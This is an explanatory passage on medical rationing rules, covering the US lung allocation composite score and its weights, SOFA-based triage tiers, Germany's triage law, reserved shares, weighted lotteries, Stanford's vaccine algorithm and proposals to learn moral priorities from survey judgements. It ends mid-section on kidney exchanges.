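A patient expected to live half of the coming year gets only a sixth of the available urgency points. The OPTN chose this curved scale to magnify differences among the patients in the most danger, who may not survive until another offer. Points for antibodies and height follow an even steeper curve, based on the share of donors the patient cannot accept, because someone who can accept one donor in 100 is far worse off than someone who can accept one in ten.

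Other factors with large weights can outweigh urgency in the total score. One of the guide's hypothetical candidates is a very small 16-year-old with extensive antibodies who can expect to live 347 of the next 365 days. Another is a 69-year-old past donor who can expect to live 200. The teenager scores 67.6 in total and the older patient 40.7, although the teenager gets 0.2 points for urgency and the older patient gets 3.2.

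### Two candidates for one pair of lungs

Irene and Paul are invented adults with the same blood type, height and antibody level, and neither has been a donor. They differ on three components, which the current formula converts into points as follows.

| | Irene, 64 | Paul, 48 |
|---|---|---|
| Expected days alive, of the next 365, without a transplant | 130 | 300 |
| Expected days alive, of the next 1,826, with a transplant | 1,200 | 1,450 |
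| Distance from donor hospital (nautical miles) | 600 | 100 |
| Urgency points | 6.83 | 0.76 |
| Survival points | 15.52 | 18.75 |
| Efficiency points | 9.75 | 13.20 |
| Total of the three | 32.10 | 32.71 |

Irene scores 6.07 points more than Paul on urgency, but 3.23 fewer on survival and 3.45 fewer on distance, so Paul ranks first by 0.61 points. She would rank above him if her expected survival without a transplant fell below about 121 days.

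How many expected days a patient must lose to offset extra distance depends on how ill the patient already is. An extra 500 miles lowers the score by 3.45 points. To make up those points, a patient who can expect 300 days would have to decline to about 176, while one who can expect 60 days would only have to decline to about 36. Urgency has the same weight in both cases, so the difference comes entirely from the curve that converts expected days into points.

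### Where the weights came from

In a December 2018 policy, the OPTN's board asked committees, including the lung committee, to move towards continuous distribution (quoted in OPTN, 2021). The lung committee began with five goals: medical urgency, survival after transplant, candidate biology, patient access and efficient placement. OPTN's *Request for Feedback* links these goals to requirements in federal transplant law and invites readers to take part in the project.

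The OPTN used the analytic hierarchy process, which the mathematician Thomas Saaty devised in the 1970s, to turn opinions about the goals into numbers. Participants compare two goals at a time on a scale from 1 (equally important) to 9 (extremely more important). A participant might judge urgency twice as important as survival after transplant and six times as important as efficiency, and survival four times as important as efficiency. These answers fill a matrix in which each entry is the importance of the row's goal relative to the column's.

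| | Urgency | Survival | Efficiency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Urgency | 1 | 2 | 6 |
| Survival | 1/2 | 1 | 4 |
| Efficiency | 1/6 | 1/4 | 1 |

The weights come from the geometric mean of each row, which for three items is the cube root of the product of the row's entries. Here the means are 2.29, 1.26 and 0.35. Dividing each by their sum, 3.90, gives weights of about 59%, 32% and 9%.

The participant's answers are slightly inconsistent. If urgency is twice as important as survival, and survival is four times as important as efficiency, then urgency should be eight times as important as efficiency, but the participant said six. The consistency check measures such gaps using the matrix's largest eigenvalue, which is exactly 3 when three comparisons are perfectly consistent and is 3.009 here. Dividing the excess over 3 by 2 gives an index of 0.0046. Dividing that by 0.58, the average index for matrices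 filled in at random, gives a consistency ratio of 0.008. Analysts usually accept a ratio up to 0.10.

If the participant had instead called efficiency three times as important as urgency, the preferences would be circular and the ratio would be about 1.06. The calculation would still produce three weights (29%, 41% and 30%), so the check is needed to detect the inconsistency.

The OPTN opened its exercise to patients, donor families, transplant staff and the general public. An open invitation attracts people who already care about the subject, so the participants are not a representative sample. Averaging their answers can also hide disagreement. If half the participants call urgency five times as important as survival and the other half say the reverse, the geometric average normally used is 1. That means equal importance, which no participant believes. Researchers have also used a different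 method, estimating weights from lay people's choices between patients described to them, but it has its own problems.

The OPTN's past decisions were a second source of weights. Stewart, Wood and colleagues (2021), in *A revealed preference analysis to develop composite scores approximating lung allocation policy*, took match runs from the old system and fitted a choice model to the order in which it had ranked candidates. Such a model estimates the weights that would most closely reproduce that order. A committee can use these weights as a starting point because people have at least lived with the policy that implied them, but the model cannot show that the weights were right.

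Neither source settled the final weights for the five goals. Committee members chose 25, 25, 15, 25 and 10 after looking at what different weights would do. A calculation like the one above would be unlikely to produce such round figures. One of the simpler aids was an interactive dashboard on which a user could change the weights and see how the order of a match run changed. The committee's chair at the time presented it in *Changes in Lung Allocation* (Lease, 2021).

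The committee needed a simulation to estimate how many people would die under the new weights, because a reordered list does not show this. A simulation replays past donors and candidates under a proposed rule, but a full one is slow, so researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology worked with UNOS on a faster method. They simulated many combinations of weights, then trained statistical models to predict the outcomes of other combinations. An optimiser could then search for the weights that gave the fewest deaths within limits set by the committee, such as a maximum travel distance. Machine learning helped to design the rule but is not used to rank patients.

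This lets committee members ask how many more patients would die if flights were shorter, rather than decide in the abstract whether efficiency should count for 10% or 15% of the score. The answers depend on how accurately the simulation predicts hospitals' responses to offers.

Valapour and colleagues ran one such simulation before adoption, using patients on the list in 2018 and 2019. They ran each of six weightings ten times. Deaths on the waiting list fell by 36% to 47% relative to the old system, and fell most when efficiency had a low weight and urgency a high one. When urgency and survival after transplant had equal weights, more of the transplants went to patients with the best expected survival. The committee chose equal weights, and so accepted a smaller reduction in waiting-list deaths in exchange for more transplants to those patients.

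### Why a weight is not the same as influence

A component changes a ranking only if candidates differ on it. The largest difference it can make is its weight multiplied by the gap between their ratings. Survival after transplant has a weight of 23.61, but if nearly everyone on a match run is expected to survive between 1,200 and 1,500 of the 1,826 days, the component separates them by less than 4 points. The weight for past donors decides few rankings because few candidates have been donors, though it may determine where those few rank. Components can also cancel out, as when the patients in most danger tend to have the poorest outlook after surgery.

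Blood type is an example of a factor whose weight designers set without enough attention to the rating scale. Type O patients can accept only type O lungs, but patients of any blood type can accept them. The old system ranked candidates with the donor's exact blood type first, as *Identical versus compatible blood typing* explains, so type O lungs went mainly to type O patients. The composite score removed that priority and gave blood type a weight of 5 to compensate.

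At launch, however, blood type was scored on the same steep curve as antibodies and height. Type O patients are incompatible with about half of all donors, which earned a rating of only 9% on that curve. A type O patient therefore received less than half a point of the nominal 5, and led an otherwise identical type A patient by about 0.4 points. An extra 30 days of predicted survival after transplant was enough to cancel that lead.

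Transplant rates for patients with blood type O fell. In a public comment on OPTN's *Update on Lung Continuous Distribution Policy*, Neeraj Sinha calls the decline unanticipated and says the simulations had underestimated the effect of removing the priority for identical blood types. According to Shin and colleagues, analyses by the International Society for Heart and Lung Transplantation also found that type O patients were at a disadvantage.

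In September 2023, six months after launch, the OPTN corrected the scale without changing the weight. The new scale gives the most restricted blood type, O, the full rating of 100% and places the others below it. Type O patients then received 5 points, type B 2.24, type A 0.30 and type AB none. A type A patient now needs about 343 extra days of predicted survival to offset a type O patient's lead. Sinha reports that the correction improved transplant rates for type O.

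The episode also shows a weakness in asking people to compare goals. A participant who says that biological disadvantage deserves a tenth of the score cannot know how much that will help a patient until someone sets the rating scale. Depending on the scale, the same answer could have given type O patients half a point or five points.

### Results since 2023

The evidence on patient outcomes is reassuring but weak. Shin and colleagues summarise the OPTN's two-year monitoring report, which compared patients before and after the change. Short-term survival after transplant was similar in both periods, and removals from the list for death or serious deterioration did not clearly increase among the sickest patients. Adult waiting-list mortality fell over a decade to about 13.3 deaths per 100 patient-years in 2023, but the decline began well before the new score was introduced.

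As with MELD 3.0, comparing the periods before and after the change cannot isolate the score's effect. At a November 2025 meeting, a lung committee member said that the system had effectively reduced mortality, and an HRSA representative replied that improvements could not be linked to it alone (OPTN, 2025). The evidence above supports the HRSA representative's view, and the 36% to 47% reduction is still a simulated result.

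Hospitals and procurement organisations also did not always follow the ranking. According to HRSA, about 15% of lungs went out of sequence in 2024, so that year's outcomes partly reflect departures from the score. HRSA found that out-of-sequence allocation rose after March 2023, and that compliance fell more in the Northeast and Midwest, where the new rule changed allocation more, than in the West.

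Without fixed geographical groups, the top of a match run contains patients at more hospitals, often further away. Each hospital has an hour to give its first response and then 30 minutes for each patient, so a committee member calculated that working through 20 candidates could take at least 11 hours. An organisation trying to place deteriorating donor lungs from a long list might well skip ahead to a hospital it expects to accept them.

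### The 2026 change in weights

In October 2025 the OPTN's board told the lung committee to consider changes that would make the ranking easier to follow. The committee looked at simulations of three new distance scales with various weights. The second scale, with a 15% weight on efficiency, reduced the typical journey by about 100 nautical miles and the median number of hospitals in the first 25 places from 16 to 14. Waiting-list deaths rose slightly, within the simulation's margin of error.

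Members were unconvinced. Out-of-sequence allocation had already been falling for about two months without a change to the score. The 11-hour problem would also remain, because it depends on the number of candidates, not the distance between their hospitals. Twelve members voted for no change while monitoring continued. Asked which option they would choose if they had to, nine picked the second scale at 15% and three abstained.

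Three days later the board adopted that fallback as an emergency measure, by 30 votes to 2. According to the OPTN (2025) summary of the meeting, members discussed how urgent the matter was and whether the recent improvement would last once attention moved elsewhere. That worry was reasonable, because people often comply better while someone is watching. But the measure did not take effect until 7 May 2026, and Sinha points out that a six-month gap is hard to reconcile with calling it an emergency.

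The new scale had more effect than the new weight. Efficiency's weight rose by half, from 10 to 15, but by the OPTN's formulas the penalty for being 600 miles away instead of 100 rose nearly fivefold, from 0.74 points to 3.45, because the new scale falls steeply between 400 and 1,000 miles. Under the earlier version Irene would have led Paul by about 2.3 points. Paul now ranks first, though neither patient's health has changed.

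All the other weights fell by the same proportion, so their sizes relative to each other did not change. Type O patients now receive 4.72 points instead of 5, but their lead over type A patients is still worth 343 days of predicted survival. However, that lead used to be more than six times the penalty for a distance of 500 miles, and it is now less than a third larger than the penalty.

Proportional cuts were only one way to free up the five points. Sinha wants the board to restore the old weights, but suggests that if efficiency stays at 15, the points should come from children's priority, reducing it from 20 to 15. This would protect type O patients at the expense of children, whom the original designers had favoured heavily. The registry's representative at the November meeting was most concerned about short candidates, who are more often women and already have lower transplant rates.

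Patients' groups also objected. The Lung Transplant Foundation complains that the change took points from categories that affect survival on the waiting list and was made without the usual prior public comment. Comments were taken afterwards, and HRSA gave the closing date as 3 July 2026. The emergency change expires in May 2027 unless the board adopts, amends or replaces it.

### The delay for other organs

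As of October 2026, no composite score of this kind is in force for kidneys, pancreases, livers or hearts. OPTN committees had worked on such scores for years when HRSA's *Modernization in Action* (2025) announced a pause on all new continuous distribution policy in July 2025. The stated reason was that the network should first understand and reduce out-of-sequence allocation under existing rules.

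A memo that September gave a more practical explanation. In *HRSA Feedback Regarding Potential Implications of Analytic Choices for OPTN AOOS Datasets*, Lynch (2025), writing as head of HRSA's transplant branch, said the main reason was limited money at a time when donor safety and other problems also needed attention. To resume, the OPTN would have to submit a plan for reducing out-of-sequence allocation of lungs and another for monitoring the next organ to adopt a composite score, possibly the heart.

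The lung reweighting is therefore also a test for the other organs, and the network is still building the tools to evaluate it. At a June 2026 meeting, a board member asked for a public dashboard showing out-of-sequence allocation by organ, partly to evaluate the lung change. Staff were still developing the dashboard at the time (OPTN, 2026).

### Adding unlike claims together

Past living donors receive 4.72 points because they gave up an organ for someone else. On the current scale, a candidate 100 nautical miles from the donor hospital has the same advantage over one about 685 nautical miles away. Many people would find it odd, or even offensive, that a longer flight can cancel out points given in gratitude. Changing the number would not answer this objection, because gratitude, danger of death and convenience of transport seem to be different kinds of reason, and adding them assumes that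 enough of any one can make up for a lack of any other.

Defenders of composite scores reply that every complete ranking makes such trade-offs. The old lung rules put a moderately ill patient just inside the 250-mile line ahead of a much sicker one just outside it, provided their blood types matched the donor's equally well. This implied that a mile at the boundary counted for more than any difference in urgency, while a mile elsewhere within the circle counted for nothing. Nobody would have defended those weights if they had appeared in a table. Stewart and colleagues' work supports the reply, because a model can derive approximate weights from a system whose rules stated none.

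Publishing the weights also lets critics object to specific numbers, which the OPTN could change. When a patient expected to live 300 days of the next year loses one of those days, the score rises by as much as it would for about 1.2 extra days of life after a transplant. For a patient expected to live 30 days, it rises by as much as it would for about 13 extra days. Sinha argues that lung allocation rewards extreme illness past the point at which a transplant does the most good, and he can dispute the figure of 13. Two transplant directors in Florida, Haytham Elgharably and Satish Chandrashekaran, object instead to the weight on five-year survival, which they say holds back older patients with scarred lungs.

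The reply refutes the view that a ranking can avoid trade-offs, but it does not show that every consideration should be open to trade-offs. A society may use strict priority classes to put some claims first, however strong the others are. The lung score itself excludes some candidates as medically unsuitable before any points are added up.

The reply also does not justify combining claims by addition. The registry's representative told the lung committee that the disadvantages of being short and having type O blood multiply. Suppose a patient's blood type is compatible with half of donors and their height with a fifth. If the two are independent, only a tenth of donors are suitable on both counts. The score rates each restriction separately and adds the points, so it has no term for the extra disadvantage of having both.

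## Priority tiers, reserved shares and lotteries

Designers who do not want to add unlike claims together can instead apply principles in strict order, reserve a share of the supply for each principle, or let principles change a patient's odds in a lottery. Hospitals and health departments planned or used all three methods during the COVID-19 pandemic, as fixed rules without machine learning.

### Tiers

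A tier system uses its first principle to sort patients into classes. Everyone in the top class comes before anyone in the next, and a second principle chooses among patients in the same class only when there is not enough for all of them. Many American states wrote tiers into their crisis standards of care, the plans that hospitals follow when an emergency overwhelms them. Most of these plans relied on the Sequential Organ Failure Assessment (SOFA) score, which gives the lungs, circulation, kidneys, liver, blood clotting and consciousness each a rating from 0 (normal) to 4. Patients with low totals, out of a maximum of 24, come first because more of them are expected to survive.

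*Accuracy of the Sequential Organ Failure Assessment Score for In-Hospital Mortality* (Miller, Han and colleagues, 2021) gives the cut-offs from three plans that other authorities widely copied.

| Tier | Pennsylvania | New York | Maryland |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0–5 | 0–7 | 0–8 |
| Second | 6–8 | 8–11 | 9–11 |
| Third | 9–11 | 12 or more | 12–14 |
| Fourth | 12 or more | none | 15 or more |

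Suppose one ventilator is free, and two invented patients, Farid and Grace, score 7 and 8. Under New York's cut-offs Farid gets the ventilator. Under the other two plans they share a tier, so the tie-break decides. A single blood test can account for the one-point difference between them, yet in New York a patient who scores 0 has no advantage over Farid at all. (The Pennsylvania and Maryland plans also took account of serious chronic illness, which this example leaves out.)

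Tiers like these save lives only if the score predicts death. Miller and colleagues checked this on 111,885 intensive-care stays by Black and White patients at 118 American hospitals in 2014 and 2015. The Pennsylvania tiers gave these results:

| Tier | Share of all stays | White patients who died | Black patients who died |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 68% | 3.8% | 2.7% |
| Second | 20% | 12.4% | 10.9% |
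| Third | 8% | 23.8% | 26.2% |
| Fourth | 4% | 50.1% | 47.7% |

Risk rises steeply from tier to tier. But two-thirds of the stays fall in the first tier, so in a severe shortage most of the hard choices would be between patients with equal priority under the plan.

The score did much worse on pandemic patients. In *Age and Saving Lives in Crisis Standards of Care*, Hermsen, Lyons and colleagues (2025) studied 7,660 adults on life support at 22 Midwestern hospitals, 90% of them positive for COVID-19. They fitted their models at 12 of the hospitals and tested them at the other ten, where SOFA had an AUC of 0.54 and New York's three tiers had 0.51, both close to chance. The results probably differ from the earlier data partly because everyone in this study needed life support, so there were fewer low-risk patients who were easy to tell apart from the dying.

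Adding age raised the AUC to 0.62 at the test hospitals, still a weak result. (The abstract gives 0.66, but the results section reports that figure for the hospitals where the researchers built the model.) SOFA alone predicted that 13% of patients under 40 would die, and 5% did. It predicted 14% for patients over 80, and 31% died. A plan that relied on SOFA alone to save the most lives would therefore have passed over many young patients with good prospects. Many states had already removed age from their plans, following guidance from the federal Office for Civil Rights. Govind Persad, a co-author of the study, had argued since 2009 for giving younger people priority, though the death rates do not depend on that view.

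Black and White patients had almost the same distribution of SOFA scores in the 2014–15 data, so an auditor who only counted how many patients of each race fell in each tier would have found little wrong. Miller and colleagues also compared deaths and found that Black patients in the first tier died less often than White patients, so the score had overstated their relative risk. The kidney component contributed to this error because it uses creatinine, which is higher on average in Black patients than in White patients with equal kidney function.

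To measure the harm, the researchers raised the cut-offs for Black patients by two points, the amount needed to equalize the average death rates of eligible Black and White patients. By this measure, the Pennsylvania plan would have wrongly denied top priority in up to 15.6% of Black patients' stays during a severe shortage. The figure is probably too high, because equal averages do not show that a Black patient who scores 7 has the same risk as a White patient who scores 5. The patients added by the higher cut-offs also came from the second tier, where 10.9% of Black patients died.

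Pandemic data mostly show the same pattern. At Hermsen and colleagues' test hospitals, SOFA predicted 13.6% mortality among Black patients, compared with an actual 12.0%, and 13.2% among Hispanic patients, compared with 8.9%. Adding age barely changed the prediction for Black patients. *Assessment of a Crisis Standards of Care Scoring System for Resource Prioritization* covers 498 patients whom staff scored during a real surge, and reports that Black patients were nearly twice as likely as other patients to be in the lowest priority group. That result alone does not show bias, since a group can score worse because it is sicker. Comparing predicted with actual deaths is a better test of bias.

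### The German triage law

Ranking by survival chance also faces a constitutional objection. A disability can worsen a patient's prognosis, and doctors may assume that it does when it doesn't, so a rule that never mentions disability can still put disabled people last. A more radical version rejects the ranking itself, on the grounds that someone with a 30% chance of survival has as much right to that chance as another person has to a 60% chance. That leaves only a lottery or order of arrival.

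Defenders reply that before anyone falls ill, everyone has a better chance of being saved under the rule that saves more people. This argument is persuasive for most people, but much less so for someone with a lifelong condition who already knows the rule will count against them.

During the pandemic, people with severe disabilities filed a complaint with Germany's Federal Constitutional Court, which ruled in 2021 that the legislature had to protect them when intensive care runs short. Parliament responded in December 2022 with section 5c of the Protection Against Infection Act, which Library of Congress' *Germany* (2025) summarises. The section allowed doctors to allocate scarce intensive care only by current, short-term probability of survival, and required them to disregard disability, age and frailty. Two doctors with at least two years' experience in intensive care had to examine the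 patient independently and agree.

This addressed the disability complaint but made the allocation somewhat less effective at saving lives. A hospital could not have used the version of Hermsen and colleagues' score that included age, however much better it predicted. The law also barred doctors from taking treatment away from one patient to give it to another, so patients who already had a bed kept it, and order of arrival still often decided who got treated.

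In September 2025, in a case brought by medical workers, the court declared Section 5c void because it conflicts with Article 12(1) of the Basic Law, which protects the freedom to practise an occupation (Bundesgesetzblatt, 2025). According to the Library of Congress, the court held that this freedom covers a doctor's choice of treatment, so only a valid law may restrict it. Section 5c was invalid because the German states, not the federal parliament, have the power to regulate triage. Two of the eight judges dissented.

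The court did not examine whether the content of the rule was constitutional, so the decision supports neither side in the argument about ranking by survival. It also left the duty from 2021 in place. Two days after the court published its decision, Germany's federal and state disability commissioners called on the states to agree on uniform rules (*Triage-Entscheidung des Bundesverfassungsgerichts*, 2025). Berlin's government told the Abgeordnetenhaus von Berlin, the city's parliament, that it would work with the other states towards such rules.

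### Reserved shares

A tier plan allocates every ventilator by the same ranking of patients. *Fair Allocation of Vaccines, Ventilators and Antiviral Treatments* (Pathak, Sönmez and colleagues, 2020) proposes a reserve system instead. The designer divides the supply into categories, each with its own ranking of patients. Staff allocate one category at a time, and a patient who receives a unit is not considered for later categories.

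The order in which open and reserved doses are allocated affects who receives them. In an invented example, ten doses are available for 20 patients, numbered by medical risk from 1 (highest) to 20. Patients 2, 5, 6, 9, 12, 14, 17 and 19 live in deprived areas. Six doses are open to everyone, and four are reserved for people from deprived areas. Both categories rank patients by risk.

| Filled first | Open doses go to | Reserved doses go to | Recipients from deprived areas |
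|---|---|---|---|
| Reserved category | 1, 3, 4, 7, 8, 10 | 2, 5, 6, 9 | 4 |
| Open category | 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6 | 9, 12, 14, 17 | 7 |

If staff fill the reserved category first, the ten doses go to patients 1 to 10, as they would with no reserve, because the four reserved doses go to people who would have received open ones anyway. If staff fill the open category first, patients 2, 5 and 6 get open doses, and the reserved doses reach further down the list to patients 12, 14 and 17, so patients 7, 8 and 10 get none.

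Here, reserving four doses and filling them last has the same result as reserving seven and filling them first. A published share therefore means little without the filling order, because officials can announce a 40% share and, by choosing the order, produce anything from no change in the allocation to a large one.

Massachusetts combined priority tiers, a reserve and a lottery in its rule for allocating monoclonal antibodies, an early COVID-19 treatment. *Breaking Barriers*, a study of one centre's patients from December 2020 to May 2021, quotes the state's instructions. Hospitals were to put people aged 65 and over and those with severe obesity first. If doses still ran short, they were to hold a lottery with 20% of units set aside for vulnerable groups, which hospitals identified from the patient's home address.

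The quoted instruction does not specify whether reserved or open doses should be filled first, but the order matters less with a lottery. Suppose 100 patients, 20 of them vulnerable, enter a lottery for ten doses, two of which are reserved for vulnerable patients. With no reserve, two vulnerable patients would win on average. With the reserve, the average is about 3.5 if hospitals draw the reserved doses first and 3.6 if they draw them last. The bigger danger is that a hospital will keep vulnerable patients out of the open draw because they have their own doses. Exactly two of them would then win, which is no better than the average without a reserve.

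Patients who belong to more than one category cause another difficulty. For example, a hospital might reserve one dose for health workers and one for people from deprived areas. Ann is a nurse from a deprived area, and Ben is a nurse from a wealthy one. If Ann takes the health workers' dose, Ben isn't eligible for the remaining dose, so it goes unused and he gets nothing. If she takes the deprived-area dose, both are treated. *Efficient, Fair, and Incentive-Compatible Healthcare Rationing* (2021) studies how to assign as many units as possible while respecting each category's ranking. Hospitals can spot such cases by hand when there are two categories, but will probably need software when there are six.

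### Weighted lotteries

Three-quarters of the life-support episodes in Hermsen and colleagues' study had a SOFA score of 7 or less, the range for New York's first tier. Choosing among patients within that tier requires another rule. *Lottery or Triage?* describes a widely cited *New England Journal of Medicine* article that recommended random allocation for patients with similar prognoses.

The case for chance is strongest when claims are nearly equal, because choosing at random then saves almost as many lives as choosing the patient more likely to survive. Suppose two patients need the same ventilator and would die without it. One has a 70% chance of surviving with it, and the other has a 68% chance. Always choosing the first saves 0.70 lives on average, and tossing a coin saves 0.69. If the chances were 70% and 30%, the coin toss would save only 0.50. When a score is as poor as SOFA was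 in the pandemic, even the two-point difference may be an error, and ranking by it gives one patient the ventilator and the other nothing for no good reason. Tossing a coin in such cases is a deliberate way to give equal claims equal chances.

A weighted lottery gives patients different chances when their claims differ somewhat. Under the University of Pittsburgh's *Model Hospital Policy for Fair Allocation of Scarce Medications to Treat COVID-19* (2020), staff calculate the basic chance by dividing the number of drug courses by the number of patients they expect over the period. They adjust it for each patient, then draw a number from 1 to 100. A patient with a 31% chance gets the drug if the number is 31 or lower. With 25 courses for 100 patients, the chances are as follows:

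| Patient | Multiplier | Chance |
|---|---|---|
| General population | 1 | 25% |
| From a deprived area, or an essential worker | 1.25 | 31% |
| Both | 1.5 | 38% |
| Likely to die within a year of another illness | 0.5 | 13% |
| Likely to die within a year, and from a deprived area or an essential worker | 0.75 | 19% |

The weights are still added, as in a composite score, but the total sets a patient's chance of being selected rather than a place in a queue, so every eligible patient has some chance. *Design and Implementation of a Weighted Lottery* (McCreary, 2024) reports that the university's hospital group, UPMC, used these weights to allocate the antiviral drug remdesivir from May to July 2020 and raised the odds for pregnant patients in June. The lottery covered 21 hospitals, according to Healio's *Weighted lottery increased access to remdesivir early in COVID-19 pandemic* (2021).

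Drawing a separate number for each patient lets a hospital decide on the day the patient becomes eligible, instead of making everyone wait for a single draw. But the number of winners varies. If 100 patients each have a 25% chance, more than 25 will win about 45% of the time. If the multipliers raise the odds for many patients, the expected number of winners can also exceed the supply, because the policy doesn't lower the basic chance to compensate. The policy also lets staff recalculate the chances as supplies change, so two similar patients may face different odds in different weeks.

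The ethicist Douglas White told The New York Times that patients who lost the lottery accepted the results, and he credited the hospitals' openness about their reasons (*Who Gets the Covid-19 Vaccine First?*). His account is encouraging but hardly independent, because he convened the group that designed the lottery.

A second lottery at UPMC shows how a fair draw can lead to an unequal result. In December 2021, UPMC received 450 doses of an antibody treatment that protected people with weak immune systems from COVID-19. McCreary, Essien and colleagues (2023) report in *Weighted Lottery to Equitably Allocate Scarce Supply of COVID-19 Monoclonal Antibody* that UPMC entered the 10,834 patients at highest risk and gave those from deprived areas two entries instead of one. People from deprived areas made up 16.6% of the pool and won 29.1% of the doses. Black patients won 41 doses, compared with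 about 32 in simulations of an unweighted lottery.

Only 125 of the 450 winners received the treatment, including 118 of the 402 White winners (29.4%) and 3 of the 41 Black winners (7.3%). Staff reached fewer Black patients by telephone, fewer of those they reached consented, and more had become ineligible, for example because they had caught COVID-19. The weighting had worked as designed, but the steps after the draw more than cancelled the gain for Black patients. Everyone in the high-risk group got an offer within about two months, as supplies improved.

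### The Stanford vaccine rule

When Stanford Medicine received its first COVID-19 vaccines in December 2020, it ranked its staff with a points formula. ProPublica's *Only Seven of Stanford’s First 5,000 Vaccines Were Designated for Medical Residents* (2020) reported that the resulting list included only seven of about 1,300 residents, but also some senior doctors who saw patients by video. Residents are doctors in training, and at Stanford they were among the staff who put breathing tubes into COVID-19 patients.

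Stanford's vaccine formula scored age, features of the job and public health guidance, according to beSpacific's *3 lessons from Stanford's Covid-19 vaccine algorithm debacle*, which quotes the health news site STAT. A chief resident explained in an email, reported by ProPublica, that residents did badly because they were young and had no assigned location to enter in the calculation, since they rotate between departments.

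A hypothetical example shows how this can happen. Suppose a rule gives one point for every ten years of age and up to five points for the infection rate in an employee's department. A 64-year-old who works from home, in a department with a middling rate, gets 8.4 points, 2 of them for the infection rate. A 29-year-old resident on the COVID-19 ward gets only 2.9 if the department field is blank and the software treats the blank as zero. SOFA calculations also usually count a missing test as zero, but a SOFA score of zero means a healthy organ, so missing data raise a patient's priority. Designers have to decide how each rule should treat missing data.

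Scoring staff by age and department was not unreasonable, and the formula was simple enough for a person to read, but reading it was not enough to reveal the problem. Counting the chosen staff by job title would have revealed it in minutes, because giving residents only seven of 5,000 places is obviously wrong to anyone who knows the hospital.

In a letter quoted by Michigan Public (2020), the residents wrote that, as they understood it, the error had been found on Tuesday and leaders had decided not to revise the list before its release on Friday. About 100 residents and fellows protested that Friday, and a director told them that the algorithm "clearly didn't work", according to BigDATAwire's *Algorithm Gets the Blame for COVID-19 Vaccine Snafu* (2020).

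Stanford's leaders apologised. A spokesperson told STAT, in *3 lessons learned from issues with Stanford’s vaccine distribution algorithm*, that the university had quickly revised the plan to include residents and fellows in the priority group, and had set up a committee to represent everyone with a stake in it. STAT also objected to blaming the tool, since people had written its instructions. A reserved share for staff who treat COVID-19 patients in person would have limited the damage by guaranteeing them a minimum number of doses, although an error in the ranking could still have changed which of them came first.

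## Learning priorities from people's judgements

Committees and officials chose the weights, tiers and reserved shares described so far. Some researchers have instead shown people descriptions of pairs of patients, asked who should get the treatment, and fitted a statistical model to the answers. A priority derived from such a model is a learned moral judgement. This work is still at the research stage.

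### Top-down, bottom-up and hybrid methods

Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg (2021), in *How AI Can Aid Bioethics*, distinguish three ways to build human morality into a computer.

A top-down method starts with a general principle, which the computer applies to the facts of each case. The lung composite score is top-down because a committee chose its goals and weights. The main difficulty is choosing the principle, because moral theorists disagree. Principles that most people accept, such as justice or respect for autonomy, are too vague to program and sometimes conflict. Simple rules such as "never lie" are easier to program but have exceptions that nearly everyone would make.

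A bottom-up method starts with judgements about cases. Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg imagine 1,000 people who each describe 100 moral problems in their own words, mark the wrong option, and then judge 100 problems that others wrote. They would train a deep-learning model on 90% of the cases and test its predictions on the rest. Nobody has to pick a theory or list the features that matter, but the model needs an enormous amount of data because any word might help to predict a judgement, even "a" or "the". Its predictions also come without reasons that a person would recognise, so a patient denied a kidney on its advice could not find out why.

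Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg prefer a hybrid method in which people first decide which features of a patient are morally relevant, and a model then estimates from their choices how much each feature counts. This takes less data, and a feature such as the other patient's age can serve as a reason for a decision.

### The hybrid method for kidneys

Researchers would first ask the public, doctors and hospital administrators which features should and should not influence who gets a kidney. They would then clarify vague answers, merge duplicates and add features that ethicists have proposed but nobody mentioned. New participants would check the result, which sorts features into relevant, irrelevant and controversial.

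In the team's preliminary surveys, the great majority of participants wanted to ignore a patient's race, religion, gender, sexual orientation, politics, wealth and dependence on state benefits. Almost all were willing to consider urgency, waiting time, likelihood of success, age, current health and life expectancy. Most would also consider smoking and drug or alcohol abuse, including abuse before diagnosis of kidney disease. Mental health, criminal records and dependants were more controversial.

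People seem to be better at naming relevant features than at stating their weights, so researchers next ask them to choose between patients whose features conflict. One patient might have a longer life expectancy, and the other might have more children and drink less. The participant chooses one or flips a coin. Coin flips show which differences the participant considers too small to matter. Researchers then train a model on some of the choices and test how well it predicts the others. They can ask about only a fraction of the possible conflicts. Three yes-or-no features give eight kinds of patient and 28 pairs, but ten features give 1,024 kinds and more than 500,000 pairs.

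The model is meant to predict what people would choose if they were informed, rational and impartial. This aim comes from ideal observer theories in moral philosophy. In the version Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg use, an ideal observer's disapproval is evidence that an act is wrong. They propose a correction for each common source of error.

Researchers would correct for ignorance by giving participants different amounts of information and measuring how their choices change. Suppose, with invented figures, that 70% of one group prefer a patient with no history of cancer to one whose skin cancer is in remission. Another group learns that this cancer barely affects survival, and only 52% of them prefer the first patient. The difference of 18 percentage points estimates the average effect of ignorance, but it does not show which members of the first group would have changed their minds. Researchers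 would need that information to model an individual surgeon's informed judgement.

To correct for confusion, researchers would vary the number of features or patients. If a participant gives a feature great weight when patients differ on nine features but little weight when they differ on three, the complexity may have confused the participant. Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg admit that such confusion is hard to tell apart from a sensible response to context. For example, a participant might rightly give less weight to a patient's having five children after learning that the patient has a conviction for child abuse.

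To correct for bias, researchers would leave out features such as race. Postal codes and other features can still stand in for race, so Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg would also compare a Black patient's chance of a kidney with a White patient's, other features being equal, and adjust the model if the chances differ. This check is difficult because a model without race as an input will treat two patients identically if they match on every feature it uses. A gap can appear only if the analyst lets some features differ, such as postal code, while holding others equal, such as urgency, and deciding which differences are legitimate is a moral judgement.

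The two authors acknowledge that they have not tested all of these corrections. They intend the finished model as an adviser, and give the example of a transplant surgeon woken at 3 a.m. with a few minutes to choose a recipient. If the choice differed from the prediction of a model trained on the surgeon's own earlier judgements, the surgeon would have a reason to reconsider or to call the ethics committee. The example fits American practice poorly, because the match run normally determines which candidate gets the offer. A model of public judgements would have more influence if designers used it to write the ranking rule.

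### The kidney-exchange study

Freedman, Schaich Borg, Sinnott-Armstrong and colleagues (2020) took a similar approach to kidney exchanges in *Adapting a Kidney Exchange Algorithm to Align with Human Values*, but without the corrections. A kidney exchange helps patients whose willing living donor is incompatible with them. If one patient's husband can donate to a stranger, and the stranger's sister can donate to the first patient, the two pairs swap. Exchanges in the United States, the United Kingdom and the Netherlands use algorithms to find the best set of swaps, often with priority weights chosen by a committee.

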